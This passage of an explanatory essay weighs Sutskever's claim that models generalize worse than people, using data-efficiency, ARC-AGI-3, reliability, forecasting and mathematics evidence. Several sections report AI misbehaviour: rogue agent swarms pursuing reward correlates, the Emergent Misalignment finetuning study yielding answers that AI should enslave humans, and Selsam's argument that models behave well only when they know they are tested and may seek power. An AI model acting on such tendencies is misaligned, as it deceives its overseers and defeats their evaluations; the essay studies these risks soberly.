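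Another objection is that children receive much more data than a count of words suggests. At 16 waking hours a day, a fifteen-year-old has been awake for about 88,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly a megabyte per second, that makes over 300 terabytes, compared with 80 terabytes for twenty trillion tokens (word fragments) of text at four bytes each. But most of what a child sees is repetitive. Sutskever pointed out that a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and gets "very low data diversity". Sight also can't be essential for mathematics, since Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as an infant, held Isaac Newton's former chair at Cambridge. So raw sensory data probably explains only part of the difference, though nobody knows how to convert hours of visual experience into an equivalent amount of text.

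Sutskever himself raised the further difficulty that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If so, people might learn well because they have much more computing power behind each example, and a better algorithm would not be enough to match them on present hardware. He is right that the existence of people proves such learning is possible, but it doesn't show whether that learning depends on one principle or many adaptations, or how much computing power a computer would need to do it. His argument makes it plausible that people have a better learning method, but leaves open whether anyone can write it down.

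### Alignment as a generalization problem

Sutskever extended the idea to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. He said that a model's ability to learn human values is fragile, as is its ability to act on them. He then asked whether these weaknesses are "instances of unreliable generalization", and added that nobody can yet say what would happen if generalization were much better.

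Some failures fit the description well. Selsam discusses a wave of incidents in 2026 in which swarms of AI agents went rogue. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, which nobody had predicted. He thinks training had rewarded something else and the agents picked up odd tendencies that merely correlated with the reward, so what they learned matched the intended lesson in training but not elsewhere.

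*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's claim. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did this about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model essentially never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

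So a narrow lesson spread very widely, the opposite of what happens to the student who can only do programming contests. This can be called unreliable generalization, since a developer wouldn't expect it, but a term that covers both skills that spread too little and bad behaviour that spreads too much explains neither. How far a lesson spreads and in which direction are separate questions. A thoughtful person who read thousands of examples of an assistant quietly sabotaging its users would also conclude that the assistant was malicious. A model that learned more efficiently might generalize the same way from fewer examples.

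Better generalization also wouldn't fix a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, because such a model would be telling two situations apart correctly. Such behaviour is the main worry in the *Personal Statement*, where Selsam argues that models increasingly recognize when researchers are testing them, so good behaviour in tests will reveal almost nothing about how they would act without human control. Sutskever also sees a danger beyond generalization. He told Patel that "the whole problem is the power", and that people might dislike what a sufficiently powerful system did even if it single-mindedly pursued something sensible, such as caring for sentient life.

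### Danger without human-like learning

Selsam is well placed to judge whether the gap between human and model generalization keeps AI from becoming dangerous, since his recent work at OpenAI has been on pre-training with less data. The stored copy of *Personal Statement* has no signature at the top, but Webb Wright named Selsam as its writer and dated it to 14 September in the Gizmodo article *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (2026).

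Selsam accepts most of what Sutskever says. He agrees that models need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, and that they lag "very far behind us" if intelligence means how efficiently a learner turns experience into competence. He also agrees that models may master benchmarks partly because the novel situations of real life are hard to simulate. But he denies that these weaknesses meaningfully limit the risk from further progress, because a system's power to steer the world can keep growing however much data it took to train.

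His reasons concern AI research. Models can already try a huge variety of approaches at small scale, analyse enormous amounts of data, and apply mathematics at the level of the Millennium Prize problems to questions in statistics and optimization. Each improvement makes them more useful for finding the next. He argues that AI research also suits them because it is largely a matter of improving a few carefully chosen measures. He also argues that models spontaneously develop unintended goals and often do extreme things to achieve them, and that being able to overpower humanity would give them new ways to do so. He concludes that nobody should be confident in a powerful model that realizes people no longer constrain it.

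The first part of this argument is convincing. Poor sample efficiency is a serious handicap where data is scarce, but much less of one in programming and mathematics, where a computer can keep generating and checking new problems. The speed of the feedback loop is more speculative, and Selsam concedes that the remaining bottlenecks show no clear trend to extrapolate. He doesn't directly contradict Sutskever's claim that today's methods won't produce a system that learns like a person. He says that a system can be dangerous without learning that way.

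### Sutskever's forecast and his company

In the interview, Sutskever predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Many listeners thought he was announcing the end of scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and computing power. He soon corrected this on X, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025, update of 28 November). He had already made part of this point to Patel, saying that the models would continue to improve without becoming "it". The assurance that progress won't stall is new, and it makes his claim harder to test, because steady gains on benchmarks no longer count against it.

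Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. He imagines something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. When Patel asked how training would have to change to make this possible, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances prevented him from discussing them.

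Those circumstances are at least partly commercial. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, and Sutskever described its work as testing whether his ideas about generalization are correct. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted that the company had reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 with no product and no revenue. Such a company needs its investors to believe that larger companies have overlooked a fundamental flaw. Sutskever may well have founded SSI because he already believed this. But outsiders can't check whether he has a remedy until he publishes a method or releases a model.

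SSI seemed close to releasing its first model in August 2026. According to 机器之心, Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast early that month that the model would come out in August. Martin Casado, a partner at another SSI investor, Andreessen Horowitz, then wrote that he had access to the most important model of the year, but did not name it. The Globes article *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia, and reported speculation that the model updates its own parameters while reading a document. That would address Selsam's complaint that models are frozen after training, but a model that keeps learning can still learn slowly or make strange mistakes. SSI does not appear to have released the model by early December 2026.

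## What the evidence says about models and people

The human–model gap has no agreed formula, so no single measurement can confirm or refute Sutskever's claim. Four quantities are easier to measure: how much data a learner needs in training, how quickly it learns a new task afterwards, how reliably it uses a skill, and how well the skill carries over to new problems.

### How much text a learner needs

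A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by age twelve. A large language model may train on 20 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many as the child hears.

The ratio leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution contributed. It also leaves out how much more the model learns from its 15 trillion words than any twelve-year-old knows, including dozens of languages, tax law, organic chemistry and a good deal of programming. A better test is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

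The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants in its standard tracks to 100 million or 10 million words of training text (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Entrants may go over the text up to ten times and use unlimited computing power (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). The 2026 edition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

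Models learn grammar well under these limits. The BLiMP test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and counts how often a model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Charpentier and Samuel's entry to the 2024 challenge (*GPT or BERT: why not both?*, 2024) scored 86.1% after training on 100 million words. Individual people agree with BLiMP's answer key about 89% of the time. But the same model scored only 58.4% on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, where guessing gives 50%. Children learn much of this by looking at and handling things, so a model that only reads is at a disadvantage however well it learns.

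The training text isn't quite what children hear, either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first challenge's text was developmentally plausible, and the rest came from high-quality sources such as Wikipedia.

Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In the smaller track of the 2025 challenge, the best system on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and its developers changed which words they hid as training went on. Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimated in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that, with unlimited computing power, combining repetition, stronger regularization, larger models and averaging over several models would match a standard method while using about a fifth of the data. A fivefold saving is very useful to a laboratory that is running out of text, but it is far smaller than a factor of 150,000.

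This evidence supports Sutskever's claim that models need far more data than people. It doesn't show that models are 150,000 times worse at learning, and for English grammar the difference may be quite small. Nobody has measured how much of the difference comes from a worse learning method and how much comes from models learning so many more things.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Researchers can also give a trained model a new task and count the moves it needs to work it out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation built for this, a set of small puzzle games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells with at most seven controls. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

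A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with people's. Let h be roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, and a the number that the model took. A model that finishes the level scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 1, and one that doesn't finish scores zero. Taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would score just 6.7% overall.

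ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game solved all of it. The baseline for each level excludes people who failed to finish it. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched the people who succeeded, which is harder than matching the average person who tried.

Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
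|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | — |

Two November 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give the standard-setup scores for that month. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably from an adapted setup.

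In the standard setup, a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game this way, although no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison. Some of the early failures occurred because the standard setup discarded the models' earlier reasoning.

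In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an adapted run of GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. However, the score counts only moves in the game, not thinking. The run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

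Training on similar games could explain some of the rise. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a result that suggests narrower progress: on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Its output gave the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one odd game could be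 an isolated setback, and Ning acknowledged that Opus 5 did improve on Witness as a whole.

Memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation, because the official scores come from 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize deliberately made different from the public ones. Practice on thousands of similar games could still teach a model what sort of rules to expect. If so, the model learns a new game quickly because it trained on a great deal of data beforehand, much like Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice. The benchmark doesn't count that data. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can behave like people without learning the same abstractions.

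These results still weaken Sutskever's claim considerably. A model that learns unseen games in fewer moves than successful human beginners is not generalizing dramatically worse than people on that task. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't capture how open-ended the real world is. The claim could therefore still hold for learning a profession.

### Getting it right every time

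Sutskever complained partly about models that do brilliantly and then fail at something simple. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), using 544 questions that are easy for people but that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

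A stricter rule would lower anyone's score. A person who answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets the same question right five times in a row with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The drop alone therefore isn't evidence of a difference between models and people. It still matters in practice, because an assistant that gets each step right 97% of the time will often fail somewhere in a fifty-step job.

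Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is a weakness, but poor evidence that people have a better general method of learning, since Sutskever himself granted that evolution may explain why people see so well.

Programming also offers a direct check on whether high scores mean useful work. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs automated tests on the model's fix. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of such projects to review fixes that had passed the tests. METR reported that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work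 after criticism.

This fits what Sutskever saw in 2025 rather well, though it doesn't show how often maintainers would reject the work of the best models of late 2026. It may be because a model writes worse code when no test is checking it, or because the tests never covered readability and the project's conventions. The evidence on reliability supports his observation that scores overstated usefulness, but doesn't establish whether weak generalization was the cause.

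### Problems with no answer to copy

Forecasting is a good test of transfer because a training set can't include events that haven't happened yet. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, between May and August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead in spring 2025 was 20 points.

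Forecasting requires applying old knowledge to new circumstances, which is close to what most people mean by generalizing. The bots' tie with professionals is therefore evidence against the claim that models are still dramatically worse at it than people. The tie doesn't show that bots learn from fewer examples, because a bot can read much more than a person can and many new events resemble old ones.

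Experiments that train a model on one kind of problem and test it on another are less flattering. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, asked whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones, and the reverse. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

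$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained a model on one level at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

Training on questions of one difficulty usually helped most on questions of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the benefit of training on the easiest tenth faded quickly on the harder half. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. A model that does well on hard problems may therefore fail on ones that people find easy,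 the kind of mismatch that puzzled Sutskever.

The seven models in this study were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and each training set had only about 76 to 1,200 questions. More importantly, no people went through the same training. A student who practises only olympiad problems might also get worse at routine exercises. The study supports the idea that training on one kind of problem mainly helps with that kind, but it can't show that people generalize better.

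Comparing models directly with people is also difficult, because a model can generalize differently without generalizing worse. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 cognitive science experiments and measured how closely their average answers followed those of human participants. On text experiments, the best model reached an R² of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, while two groups of people would agree at about 0.93. But many of the questions, such as who deserves the blame for an accident, have no correct answer. On the eleven experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

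In one experiment, a number game, participants saw that an unknown program had produced 15, 39 and 35, and judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Only 2 of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes every time. The models generalized from the three examples to a broad rule, that the program produces odd numbers, while people also considered the possibility that it mainly produces numbers in the teens and thirties. Wu and colleagues selected this case and others because the disagreement was sharp, and call them "illustrative rather than representative". Neither answer is a mistake, so the case does not settle Sutskever's claim.

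In another of their examples, which does have a right answer, people had to match an object hidden under a cloth to one of two uncovered objects, and 97% of them correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine runs out of ten. Gemini described the folds of the cloth as a flat surface with four legs. This is a failure to apply knowledge of how cloth hangs, although it may have started with misperceiving the picture.

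*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis that month with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, and a computer checked every step. Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text, because no such proof existed. The result is strong evidence that models can go beyond their training data, and it challenges the view that they can only recombine solutions they have already seen.

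The proof doesn't measure sample efficiency, though. Claude had trained on far more mathematics than any person could read in a lifetime, and a finished proof doesn't show how many examples and failed attempts its author needed. A learner could need ten thousand times as much practice as a mathematician and still prove something no mathematician had. The result therefore weakens the part of Sutskever's claim about new problems, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it doesn't affect the part about learning from little data.
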